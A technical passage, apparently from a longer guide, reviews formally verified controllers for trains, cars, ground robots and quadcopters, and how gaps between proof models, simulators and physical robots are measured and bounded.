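In the version of the European Train Control System that researchers have studied in dL, a control centre tells each train by radio how far it may travel, and extends the limit as the track ahead becomes free. Platzer and Jan-David Quesel proved in 2009, using the older KeYmaera, that a train following this protocol never passes its limit. The official specification doesn't say when the train has to start braking, so they derived the point with the same calculation as for the ground robot and a wall. The control centre also must not pull the limit back so far that the train can no longer stop in time. Platzer counts this study among those whose proofs the software completed fully automatically.

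For a train, the braking term of the sum is much larger than the reaction term. At 40 m/s, a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1,600 m to stop. If it can accelerate at 0.25 m/s² and reacts within a second, the delay adds only 60 m. Brakes that are 10% weaker than assumed add 178 m. Anyone judging such a proof should therefore check the assumed braking power before the computer's reaction time. Platzer also lists among the applications of KeYmaera X a 2017 railway proof whose model includes the time that air pressure takes to spread through a train's brakes.

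### Cars that follow one another

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled a street on which every car has it and proved that no two cars collide, however many there are and even if new ones join the lane. A car may accelerate only if it could still stop behind the car in front:

`gap > v²/2b − u²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)`

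Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car in front. The following car can always brake at b or more, and the car in front never brakes harder than B, which is at least as large as b.

If the example robot follows an identical one and both are moving at 1 m/s, their braking distances cancel out and the follower needs a gap of only 0.16 m, compared with 0.41 m in front of a wall. If the robot in front can brake twice as hard, the gap has to be 0.28 m. But if the robot in front hits something and stops dead, its braking distance is zero, and the follower needs the full 0.41 m. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a pile-up that begins with another collision.

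The cars also need each other's positions and speeds, which they may exchange by radio, but messages can get lost. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, combined the proved controller with a model of wireless communication. The longer the controller allows for an update to arrive, the more likely one is to get through, but the less the car can safely accelerate in the meantime.

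The cruise-control study did not involve a real car. Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control* page has a KeYmaera proof for a single lane and a highway simulation as a visual aid. In both the train and cruise-control studies, the researchers verified controllers they had written themselves, so neither study could find faults in an existing product the way the surgical and aircraft studies did.

### How close the studies came to hardware

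*Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a cruise control for stop-and-go traffic that its developers proved safe in KeYmaera. They then checked how well it performs in Simulink, a simulation program. *Compositionality and Reconfiguration for Distributed Hybrid Systems* reports a proof that any number of aircraft can avoid one another, even when others approach without knowing about the manoeuvre. In 2018, Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy, a set of tools that turns a proved model into machine code, to put a controller on a small laboratory robot.

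The main dL studies from 2009 to 2022, apart from those about learned controllers, compare as follows.

| Machine and study | Prover | Property proved | Evidence beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| European trains, Platzer and Quesel, 2009 | KeYmaera | The train never passes its limit | None, model only |
| Cars with cruise control, Loos and colleagues, 2011 | KeYmaera for a single lane | No car hits another | Simulation as an illustration |
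| Ground robots, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013 | KeYmaera | The robot hits nothing while it is moving | None, model only |
| Surgical robot, Kouskoulas and colleagues, 2013 | KeYmaera and KeYmaeraD | The tool never crosses a plane | None, but the reaction time comes from the real robot |
| Groups of aircraft, 2013 | KeYmaeraD | No two aircraft get too close | None, model only |
| Cars in stop-and-go traffic | KeYmaera | The car keeps a safe distance | Simulator |
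| Airliners with ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues, 2015 | KeYmaera | Advice from within a region prevents near collisions | Check of the real system's table |
| The same, Jeannin and colleagues, 2016 | KeYmaera X | The same, with later corrections | Check of the real system's table |
| Ground robots, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017 | KeYmaera X | Four kinds of collision avoidance, and reaching a goal | None, model only |
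| Trains with air brakes, 2017 | KeYmaera X | The train never passes its limit | None, model only |
| Small ground robot, VeriPhy, 2018 | KeYmaera X and two other provers | The robot stops before an obstacle | Laboratory robot |
| Airliners with ACAS X, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021 | KeYmaera X | A manoeuvre that avoids a near collision exists | None, model only |
| Car with stationary obstacles, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022 | KeYmaera X | The corrected controller stops in time | None, model only |

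None of these studies followed a proved controller in everyday use. Even the check of the ACAS X table ran on a computer cluster, not in an aircraft.

These cases give good reason to use such proofs during design. Trying to prove the surgical controller safe exposed an error that its developers had noticed but could not assess, and the ACAS X regions gave that system's developers specific encounters to test. Each proof also made explicit the conditions under which an action is safe.

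There is much less evidence about whether the proofs' assumptions hold. None of the four main studies, on the surgical robot, ACAS X, European trains and cruise control, checked its assumptions by taking measurements on the physical machine. The surgical study used the robot's known reaction time, and the ACAS X studies took their figures for pilots from earlier research. A developer who presents a KeYmaera X proof together with braking distances and reaction times measured on the robot being sold has done more to check the assumptions than any of these four studies.

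## Checking the idealized models of motion and actuators

The ground-robot proofs assume that the robot moves exactly in the direction it is pointing and brakes at full strength as soon as the controller commands it to. Neither assumption holds for real robots. Model mismatch is any difference between the plant in a proof and the physical robot. It threatens a safety claim when it lets the robot travel farther than the theorem allows for or leave a path the theorem relies on.

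### What the equations leave out

People who train robots in simulators have studied these differences closely, because a controller that works in simulation often fails on the real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) lists many causes. Most simulators treat robots as rigid, but real arms bend and vibrate under load, and their joints have some spring and play. Contact is even harder to model, because materials deform, friction changes with speed, and surfaces switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Platzer's bouncing ball model reduces all of this to one number, c. Simulators also accumulate errors because they advance in small time steps, but this problem doesn't affect a dL proof, which works with the differential equations directly.

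For a wheeled robot that must stop in time, the idealized model's important omissions are tyre slip, slopes, load and suspension. School physics is enough to estimate how much each one matters.

A tyre can push against the floor with at most μ times the weight it carries, where μ is the friction coefficient. The robot therefore can't accelerate by more than μg in any direction, and this limit applies to braking and turning combined. At 1 m/s on an arc with a radius of 0.26 m, the tightest that its 90° view allowed, the example robot needs 3.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or 4.3 m/s² in total if it also brakes at 2 m/s². A dry floor with μ = 0.6 provides up to 5.9 m/s², but a wet one with μ = 0.3 provides only 2.9 m/s², so the robot slides.

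The ground-robot model has no friction coefficient μ, so it includes runs that are impossible on any real floor. The robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m would need a sideways acceleration of 50 m/s², about five times gravity. The theorem for sharp turns is still true, but it allows a shorter distance to obstacles because the robot in the model stays on its tight circle. On ordinary wheels, a real robot would slide outwards, towards the obstacles that the shorter distance let it approach.

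On a wheelchair ramp with a gradient of 1 in 12, gravity pulls the robot downhill at 0.81 m/s², which leaves 1.19 of its 2 m/s² of braking. Cargo as heavy as the robot itself halves its braking power if the brakes can apply only a fixed force. (If tyre grip is the limit instead, cargo matters much less, since grip grows with weight.)

Braking also shifts weight onto the front wheels. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.5 m above the floor and 0.15 m behind the front wheels tips forward if it brakes harder than 2.9 m/s². If it lifts a load and the centre of mass rises to 0.8 m, the limit falls to 1.8 m/s². Full braking, which the proof relies on, would then tip the robot over. A soft suspension makes this worse because the body leans forward.

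### From a moving point to a car with tyres

Engineers choose among several standard models of a vehicle, which differ in how much of this physics they include.

| Model | What it describes | Where it becomes inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Point with commanded speed | The speed changes at once to whatever the controller sets | Above a speed of about 2bε, where the ignored braking distance exceeds the distance covered in one reaction time |
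| Point mass | The speed changes at a limited rate | Wherever it matters how tightly the vehicle can turn |
| Dubins path | The vehicle drives arcs and straight lines, with a smallest radius | Where turning the wheels takes time: at 10 m/s, half a second of steering covers 5 m |
| Kinematic bicycle | The steering angle and wheelbase determine the radius, and tyres never slip | As the sideways acceleration v²/r approaches the available grip μg, with visible errors well before that |
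| Dynamic bicycle | Mass, rotation and tyre forces determine the motion | Where the tyre data are wrong, or a wheel lifts off the ground |

The ground-robot model is a Dubins model with acceleration added. The model for the small laboratory robot on which VeriPhy was first tried was much cruder. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as straight-line motion with direct control of the speed. The controller may drive on if the remaining distance is at least the top speed times the longest time between decisions. To stop, it sets the speed to zero.

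With this rule, the example robot could drive at 1 m/s with a wall 0.1 m ahead. It would reach the wall at full speed just as it began to brake, and it needs 0.25 m to stop. At 0.1 m/s the model is quite good, since the robot needs only 2.5 mm to stop. For this robot, the threshold 2bε is 0.4 m/s. Bohrer and colleagues call the early model overly simplistic, but it suited the slow robot they tested.

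The kinematic bicycle model fails more gradually. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m to follow an arc with a radius of 50 m, the model gives a steering angle of 3.1°. Real tyres slip a little sideways in a bend, so a car might need 3° of extra steering for each g of sideways acceleration. With its wheels at 3.1° and a speed of 3 m/s, such a car follows an arc with a radius of 51 m and is 7 cm off its path after 20 m. At 12 m/s, the radius is 64 m and the car is 0.9 m off after the same distance, although it is still far from skidding. The extra radius grows with the square of the speed, so the speed at which the model becomes too inaccurate depends on how much deviation the safety claim can tolerate.

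### Why provers favour simple equations

Sines would make the arithmetic at the end of a ground-robot proof undecidable. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sines can express any question about whole numbers, including some that no algorithm can answer.

Mitsch and colleagues avoid sines by storing the robot's direction as a vector (dx, dy) that turns according to `dx' = −ω·dy, dy' = ω·dx`. The vector keeps its length of 1 because dx² + dy² changes at the rate −2ω·dx·dy + 2ω·dx·dy, which is zero. Neither dx nor dy can exceed 1, so neither of the robot's coordinates changes faster than its speed. KeYmaera X can therefore work without calculating the robot's curved path, using only the fact that the robot stays inside a square centered on its previous position, with a half-width equal to the distance driven.

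This simplification also makes some mismatches between the model and the robot harmless. For static and passive safety, the required distance applies in every direction, so a robot that slides onto a wider arc is still inside the square, provided that it doesn't travel farther than the model predicts. Steering errors therefore don't invalidate these two guarantees, although weak brakes can. Passive orientation safety does depend on the arc, because the robot must stop before it leaves the area it could see. A buyer should therefore look closely at braking for any claim, and also at steering if the claim is about lanes or planned paths.

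Including tyres in the model would make the proof harder. The most widely used formula for tyre force takes the sine of an arctangent, and a dynamic model needs further variables for sideways speed and rotation. Mitsch and colleagues warn that detailed models may need to be simplified by hand, for example by hiding irrelevant facts, before the arithmetic software can handle them. It is usually easier to bound the tyres' effect than to model it, because the proof doesn't need the tyre formula if someone can establish that braking never falls below b.

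### Between the command and the motion

The original dynamic window algorithm assumes that speed is constant between decisions and jumps at each one. Mitsch and colleagues chose a more realistic model in which speed changes smoothly but acceleration jumps, for example from A to −b. Real motors can't make acceleration jump either. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a controller's command typically passes through the manufacturer's own control loops and filters, which customers often can't inspect, and then through power electronics to a motor that also responds with a lag.

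A proof can account for actuator lag by adding it to the reaction time ε. Suppose that braking builds up gradually, reaching 63% of its full strength after 0.1 s and 95% after 0.3 s. The example robot then needs 0.34 m to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.25 m. If the brakes did nothing for 0.1 s and then came on fully, it would need 0.35 m. The gradual build-up never needs more distance than the pure delay, so adding 0.1 s to ε is enough. With moving obstacles, this raises the required distance from 1.06 m to 1.38 m. Power electronics add a few hundred microseconds of delay, which adds about a millimetre and can usually be ignored.

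Irregular timing, or jitter, is acceptable as long as every interval stays below ε, because the controller in the model may also run at irregular intervals. An average response time from a data sheet cannot show that this condition holds, because the longest interval is what matters. For example, a computer that normally responds within 0.05 s but pauses for 0.3 s once a day has a reaction time of at least 0.3 s.

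An actuator is saturated when it has reached its limit and a larger command produces no more output. The symbols A and b already represent such limits, but the real limits change. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which falls under heavy load and varies with temperature and the battery's age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model this. Wear and heat also change how motors and joints behave, so a value of b measured on a new robot may be too high a year later.

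Many actuators also have a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement. This matters more for the refined theorem, whose safety test uses the chosen acceleration instead of A. That lets the robot drive closer to obstacles, but it relies on the actuator to deliver the chosen acceleration. If the controller commands the example robot to slow at 0.5 m/s², the test requires 0.90 m. But if the command falls in the dead zone, the robot continues at constant speed and needs 0.95 m. The simpler theorem always requires 1.06 m, so the robot would still have enough room.

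### Wrong numbers and missing physics

A wrong value for b is easy to correct, at least in principle, by measuring the brakes again and putting the new value into the formula. But if the model leaves out relevant physics, no value of its existing parameters will make it right. Aljalbout and colleagues make the same distinction for simulators, saying that fitting a simulator's parameters to data may not work when its basic assumptions are wrong, such as when it treats a flexible body as rigid.

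Suppose an engineer models a robot's stopping distance as s²/2b, where s is its speed and b is its braking deceleration, but the real brakes do nothing for 0.1 seconds and then slow the robot at 2 m/s². The engineer measures stops from several speeds and calculates b from each.

| Speed | Real stopping distance | Value of b that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 1.67 m/s² |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.43 m/s² |
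| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 1.11 m/s² |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.67 m/s² |

Even the lowest value of b fails at any speed below 0.2 m/s. The value needed to explain the measurement approaches zero as the speed does, so no positive b is safe at every speed. Adding a delay to the model fixes this. Values that drift systematically with speed, load or temperature are a warning sign that an engineer who tests at only one speed will miss.

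Sometimes the missing effect needs its own equation, as air-brake pressure did in the 2017 railway proof. More often, researchers keep the equations simple and allow for a bounded error.

### Bounds and disturbances

The simplest repair is to choose pessimistic values for A, b, ε and V, which requires no new proof because they are symbols in the theorem. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b to the minimum specification of the brakes, or to what the current terrain allows. They add that a robot that knows more about its current situation can use less pessimistic values.

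Changing the values during a drive needs care, though, because the theorem treats them as constants. Suppose the example robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.30 m from a wall. On a dry floor it can still stop, since it needs 0.25 m. If it rolls onto a wet patch where b is only 1 m/s², it needs 0.50 m, and no control decision can prevent a collision. The robot has to start using the lower value before it reaches the patch.

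Mitsch and colleagues also proved a theorem about actuators that deliver less than the controller requests. Before each period of motion, the model multiplies the chosen acceleration by a factor δ, which can be any number from Δ to 1. The bound Δ must be greater than zero, because brakes that fail completely can't stop the robot. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at full strength on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground with only bΔ. The controller's test therefore replaces b by bΔ throughout:

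`distance > s²/(2bΔ) + V·s/(bΔ) + (A/(bΔ) + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))`

The acceleration A stays at full strength. If the brakes may deliver as little as half their nominal strength, Δ is 0.5 and the example robot needs 1.91 m of clearance instead of 1.06 m. A slower reaction similarly increases the clearance needed, and the two together increase it further. The last column gives the speed at which the robot is allowed to start accelerating when the nearest obstacle is 1.06 m away.

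| Assumption | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Speed allowed with 1.06 m of room |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1.06 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Brakes at half strength | 1.91 m | 0.57 m/s |
| Reaction time 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.72 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Both | 2.79 m | 0.21 m/s |

At 1 m/s, weak brakes increase the distance the robot needs more than a slow reaction does, but when room is short, a slow reaction reduces the robot's speed more. Driving slowly greatly reduces the braking distance, but an obstacle can still approach while the robot is waiting to react. At the door, with obstacles 0.25 m away, the example robot could drive at 0.13 m/s. Half-strength brakes reduce that to 0.03 m/s, and with a reaction time of 0.3 s the robot may not start at all.

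A developer who sets Δ to 0.5 because of one wet patch makes the robot slow everywhere. A narrower bound that holds most of the time would allow higher speeds, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that it turns the guarantee into a probability of safety. A developer who bases the bound on 99% of measured stops should include that figure in the safety claim.

In the theorem, δ stays constant during each period of motion, although real brakes may fade continuously. This restriction is minor because a period can be arbitrarily short, so the model includes runs in which the braking strength changes every millisecond. While the robot is accelerating, full strength is the worst case anyway.

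More importantly, the model only multiplies the commanded acceleration by δ, whereas a slope adds to the acceleration. If a robot has stopped on a ramp and its controller commands zero acceleration, the modeled acceleration is zero for any δ, but the real robot rolls away unless something holds it. δ also cannot exceed 1, so the model excludes a robot that accelerates downhill faster than its controller intended.

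To account for slopes and gusts of wind, the model needs a disturbance term w, as in `s' = a + w`, where w can be anything between −W and W. Braking may then be as weak as b − W, and acceleration as strong as A + W. On the wheelchair ramp, W is 0.81 m/s², and the same calculation as before gives 1.79 m. The published theorem doesn't include w, so this version would need a new proof, and its model would need a brake that holds the robot still once it has stopped.

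### A wider path

Bohrer and colleagues prove that a robot follows a planned path. A longer stopping distance wouldn't account for sideways drift, so they widen the path. Their planner supplies waypoints, each with a curvature k and a range of permitted speeds. The theorem allows the robot to be anywhere within a fixed tolerance of the arc to the waypoint, whereas an ideal robot would follow the arc exactly.

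They describe the waypoint's position as seen from the robot, with x pointing forwards and y to the left:

`x' = v(k·y − 1), y' = −v·k·x, v' = a`

If the robot drives straight ahead, k is zero and the waypoint approaches at speed v. The equations again contain no sines. Bohrer and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that the robot stays within the tolerance, respects the speed limits at the waypoints, and can always drive the rest of the way. The theorem doesn't cover obstacles, so the planner has to choose waypoints and speeds that keep the whole widened path clear.

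One tolerance covers both imperfect actuators and the difference between ideal and real motion. Bohrer and colleagues say a developer could enlarge it to allow for sensor error too, but their guarantee assumes perfect sensing. With a single tolerance, nobody has to model each effect separately. But if a car uses up most of it, an engineer can't tell from that alone whether the cause is worn steering, poor tyres or a slow computer.

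They tested the approach in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own, more detailed vehicle physics. Ordinary controllers, including one that only switches between extreme commands, could keep the simulated car within the widened path, but more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often. The experiment fairly tests whether simple equations with a tolerance can cover more complicated ones. It is weaker evidence about a real car, because AirSim is also a model and includes only the effects its developers chose.

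A wider path also takes up more of the lane. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side. The car in the bicycle example is 0.9 m off its path after 20 m at 12 m/s, which would put it over the line if nothing corrected its steering. To keep the car in its lane, a developer can slow it down, improve its steering controller or plan shorter arcs. Increasing the tolerance to 1 m would make the proof's assumption easier to meet, but the widened path would no longer fit in the lane.

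### A verified limiter in flight

In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues from the VeriDrone project at the University of California, San Diego, used Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant, instead of KeYmaera X. They verified one module that limits a quadcopter's velocity and another that limits its altitude, and ran both on a real quadcopter. In a test flight in September 2015, the pilot flew aggressively near the altitude limit at full throttle. The limiter intervened repeatedly, and the quadcopter stayed within its bounds.

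An altitude limit is a good test of actuator assumptions. The rotors of an ordinary quadcopter can't push it downwards, so the most they can do to stop a climb is to stop lifting and let gravity slow it. Without air resistance, a quadcopter climbing at 3 m/s would then rise another 0.46 m before stopping. If the motors take 0.1 s to respond, it rises about 0.3 m more. A limiter proved safe for motors that respond instantly could therefore overshoot its limit by about 0.3 m, unless the proof or the settings leave a margin.

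The flight is better evidence about actuators than a simulation, because the quadcopter's motors had real delays. But an upper limit is a favourable case, because gravity slows a climb whatever the battery's charge. To stop a descent above a lower limit, the motors must produce more lift than the quadcopter weighs, possibly with a nearly empty battery. One flight that stays below its limit also doesn't show how much of the margin the motor delay used up. Later work in the project verified controllers for a model in which the aircraft accelerates exactly as commanded, and again tested them in flight. To judge such tests as evidence, a reader needs to know the highest altitude and climbing speed in each flight, and how full the battery was.

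## Measuring how far model and simulator depart from the robot

Engineers have to obtain the bounds on braking power, delay and disturbance from the physical robot. They usually fit a model to measurements by choosing the parameters that minimize the average error, but this method doesn't suit a safety proof. If a robot's braking varies between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² from stop to stop, the best average fit is about 2 m/s², and roughly half of all stops are longer than the model predicts. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, point out that a property proved about a model carries over to the real system only if the model accounts for all deviations between the two.

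### Widening the model until it contains the robot

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich works on a property called reachset conformance. Reachability analysis yields a model's reachable set for each moment, which here contains every output, such as a position, that the model could produce. The model is reachset-conformant if this set always contains whatever the real robot does. The robot then can't reach any place that the model can't reach, so a proof of collision avoidance carries over. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, look for such a model in recordings. For a simple robot, the procedure looks like this:

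1. Run the robot many times and record the starting state, the commands and the measured outputs of each run.
2. Take a simple model of the motion and add uncertainty to it, such as an unknown disturbance of up to W in the acceleration.
3. Compute the model's reachable sets for the start and commands of each recorded run.
4. Enlarge the uncertainty until these sets contain every measurement, but no further than necessary.
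5. Verify the enlarged model.

Suppose the example robot brakes from 1 m/s while a sensor reads its position ten times a second. With b = 2 m/s², the model predicts that the robot stops at 0.25 m after 0.5 s. In the worst recorded run, it is at 0.31 m by then and still rolling. If W is 0.5 m/s², the model's reachable set at that moment extends from 0.20 m to 0.31 m and just contains the measurement. The proof must then allow for braking as weak as 1.5 m/s² and acceleration as strong as 1.5 m/s². The distance required from a moving obstacle rises from 1.06 m to 1.42 m, by the same calculation as for the wheelchair ramp.

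When a model has several kinds of uncertainty, many combinations of their sizes produce reachable sets that contain the data. Lützow and colleagues give each kind a scaling factor and use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find factors that keep the reachable sets small but large enough to contain all the measurements.

Where the uncertainty goes in the model also matters. The earlier robot's brakes do nothing for 0.1 s and then deliver 2 m/s². At the first reading, this robot is at 0.10 m, which the model can reach only without any braking, so W has to be 2 m/s². The enlarged model is conformant but useless, because it includes robots that never slow down, for which no distance is safe. If the model includes the delay instead, W can stay at zero.

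Combining this method with a theorem prover can give false assurance, because a measurement may lie inside the enlarged set that a reachability tool computes but outside the exact one. Lützow and Althoff therefore warn that safety carries over only if the later verification uses the same algorithm or one that enlarges the sets even more. KeYmaera X proves properties of the model's exact runs, so it might prove a property that the measured robot violates. The 2026 method avoids this by fitting the data into a set that lies inside the exact one.

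### What the recordings leave unproved

Because recordings are finite, Lützow and Althoff state that reachset conformance can only be checked for the given samples, not proven in general.

Measurements from the next run may fall outside the model's reachable sets. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes models of a robot built from ten recordings at speed settings of 0.1 and 0.2. The reachable sets contained all measurements from new runs at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175. At 0.25, above the recorded speeds, the contact force was so large that the robot's mounting tilted, an effect absent from the recordings, and the measurements left the reachable sets.

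Statistics can limit how often this happens. Lützow and colleagues define coverage as the probability that the fitted model contains a new run. If n is the number of recorded runs and d the number of scaling factors, then on average

`coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1)`

A stronger version also gives a confidence level. For a pendulum with five scaling factors, 500 recorded runs are enough for 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising coverage to 98% at the same confidence requires about 1,160 runs. In a simulated test with a pendulum 5% longer than in the model, coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound in 5 of 2,400 repetitions, where up to 24 would have been acceptable.

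The example robot with W as its only scaling factor needs 459 recorded stops for 99% coverage with 99% confidence. Recording that many is practical, but a delivery robot that stops 200 times a day could still behave outside its model twice a day on average. Most of these stops would be harmless, since there is rarely an obstacle exactly at the safe distance, but the proof wouldn't cover them. To reduce the rate to one stop in a million with the same confidence, the developer would have to record about 4.6 million stops without refitting the model in between.

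The guarantee also applies to the measurements rather than the robot's true position. If the sensor always reads 2 cm short, the model's predictions can include every reading but not the robot's actual position, so the developer should measure with a separate, more accurate system. A dL theorem also covers the moments between readings, which the recordings miss. At 1 m/s and ten readings a second, the robot travels 10 cm from one reading to the next.

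### Comparing a simulator with the robot

Developers often test a controller in a simulator that is more detailed than the equations in a proof. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given controller does in each. A cautious controller can do equally well in both even if the simulator's physics is wrong.

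They sort the causes of the reality gap into four groups. Two of them, dynamics and actuation, include the mismatches already described. The third is perception, which includes sensor noise and how realistic the simulated images look. The fourth is system design. Real robots lose messages, and they may have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that the simulator lacks. Their control loops may also run at a different rate than the simulator's.

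The survey describes two common ways to measure the gap. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient compares how well several controllers perform in the simulator and on the robot. It is close to 1 when the controllers that do better in the simulator also do better on the robot. This helps a developer choose between controllers, but it is little help in judging safety. If three controllers stop the simulated robot in 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 m and the real one in 0.30, 0.375 and 0.45 m, the correlation is exactly 1, although every real stopping distance is 50% longer.

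For the other measure, offline replay error, a developer records a real run, gives the simulator the same commands, and averages the squared distance between the two trajectories:

`error = (1/T) · Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖²`

A simulator's average error can be small even when one error is large enough to cause a crash. If the simulator is off by 1 cm at nine readings and by 10 cm at the tenth, its root-mean-square error is 3.3 cm, but a proof must allow for the full 10 cm.

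### Simulation gap functions

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used such comparisons to bound the gap between simulator and robot with at least a chosen probability. They added this bound to the simulated model as uncertainty, then designed and verified a controller in simulation, with no hardware tests beyond those used to find the bound. They demonstrated the procedure on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots.

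Their gap is a single number, so it has to be large enough for the worst situation and is then too large everywhere else. A simulation gap function γ instead gives a separate bound for each state x and command u:

`|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)`

Here f(x, u) is the next state under a simple model, and f̂(x, u) the next state under the more realistic system. Each coordinate of the state has its own γ. A designer can then treat the realistic system as the simple model plus a disturbance of at most γ.

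In principle f̂ could be the physical robot, but the two main studies use a simulator. The first, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), learns γ with a neural network. Sangeerth and Jagtap sampled states and commands densely enough that every other state and command is within a small distance of a sample. They ran the model and the simulator for one step from each sample, and trained the network to stay above the observed gap while keeping its output small. They then added a constant to cover the states and commands between samples.

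The constant depends on the assumption that the gap changes at no more than a fixed rate as the state or command changes, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If this is true, the bound holds everywhere with certainty, not just with some probability. But the researchers estimate the rate from data, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The assumption itself can also fail on a real floor, because grip may drop abruptly at the edge of a wet patch.

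They tested the method on a pendulum and on a Mecanum bot, whose special wheels let it drive sideways. In the Gazebo simulator, a controller designed with the simple model alone drove the bot into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached the target. In another simulator, PyBullet, the pendulum stayed within its permitted range only when its controller was designed with the gap function.

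Sangeerth and Jagtap don't give a total number of samples, but covering the bot's 3 m by 3 m area and all its commands at their sample spacing takes at least 180 million position-command pairs. A physical robot would need more than a year and a half of non-stop driving to try each pair for one 0.3 s step.

### When the simulator is random

Realistic simulators add random noise, so the same command can lead to different results. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap ran a simulated TurtleBot, a small research robot, 1,000 times from the same starting point. Its controller relied on an earlier gap function that ignored randomness, and 44 runs ended in a collision.

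The new function bounds the gap between the model and the simulator's average next state. Estimating this average for the TurtleBot took 8.7 hours, with each pair of state and command repeated 1,000 times. Because the estimate may be wrong, the guarantee is probabilistic, at 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum. With the new controller, the TurtleBot hit nothing in 1,000 runs.

The guarantee applies only to the average trajectory, as the researchers acknowledge. A robot that stops 10 cm from a wall on average may still hit it in some runs if its stopping point varies by 15 cm. The 1,000 clean runs are therefore better evidence about individual runs than the theorem is.

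A reader can check any bound of this kind by comparing it with the distance the robot can cover in one step. The Mecanum bot moves at most 0.30 m per step in each direction, and the published constants give a bound of up to 0.31 m, of which 0.20 m is the allowance for points between samples. The TurtleBot moves at most 0.01 m per step, and its published bound is 0.11 m. If a simulator could depart from the model by that much at every step, no controller could reliably keep the robot away from obstacles, so the successful runs can't follow from these bounds as published. The 95.95% is also doubtful, because the study's formula gives only about 57% with its stated variance bounds.

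Neither study used a physical robot, and both leave real-world data to future work. They bound only the gap between model and simulator. The gap between model and robot can be larger by as much as the gap between simulator and robot. Akella and colleagues had already used hardware, so their earlier work is stronger evidence on this point.

### From one step to a whole stop

A gap function bounds the error of a single step, but a safe distance must account for the error accumulated over all the steps until the robot stops. Suppose the example robot's position can depart from the model by 1 cm in each step, at ten steps a second. The robot takes 0.65 s to react and stop, which is about seven steps. If the errors add up without compounding, it may travel 7 cm farther than the model predicts, and the required distance rises from 1.06 m to 1.13 m.

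The errors can also compound. If each step enlarges the existing error by 20% before adding another centimetre, the total after seven steps is 13 cm. This can happen with an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, where a small tilt quickly becomes a larger one.

Even for an ordinary robot, adding up the position errors from each step can badly underestimate the total error. If a robot's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², its position is off by only 0.25 cm after the first 0.1 s of braking from 1 m/s. Seven such errors would add up to less than 2 cm, but the robot actually stops 8.3 cm too late, because it is also moving slightly too fast after each step and this error in speed carries over into all later steps. A one-step bound is therefore useful for a proof only if it covers the error in speed as well as position, and the proof has to carry both errors through to the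 end of the stop.

### Statistical verification in simulation

If a proof is too difficult, a developer can run a controller in many randomly chosen simulated scenarios and count the failures. When 459 independent scenarios all end safely, the developer can claim with 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of such scenarios. The calculation doesn't depend on the controller's complexity, so it is useful for neural networks.

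In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) built this check into training. They trained a neural controller for a small region of starting states, tested it at the 99% and 1% levels, and enlarged the region each time it passed. For a pole on a cart, the final region was 6 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically for a simple linear controller, and for a quadcopter it was 224 times as large. Four controllers trained by more common methods failed in 7% to 20% of scenarios in the final cart region.

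The 1% is a share of the scenarios sampled in the simulator. If the controller always failed in one corner that made up 0.5% of the region, the claim would still be true, but a robot that kept having to work in that corner would fail constantly. The claim also doesn't bound the reality gap, so Curcio and colleagues tested the controllers on real machines. Both neural controllers kept the pole upright and flew the quadcopter through its waypoints, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. The linear controller, whose mathematical certificate covered only a linear model, failed the quadcopter test with the fan.

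In another comparison, two quadcopter controllers from the first stage of training also passed the statistical check, but only for the small initial region. Neither could complete the waypoint course in Gazebo, a different simulator from the one used for the check. The course may have taken them outside that region, or Gazebo's physics may have been different enough to make them fail. A developer who reported only "statistically verified" would have left out the region and simulator used for the check, which the buyer needed to know.

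### One robot, one floor, one season

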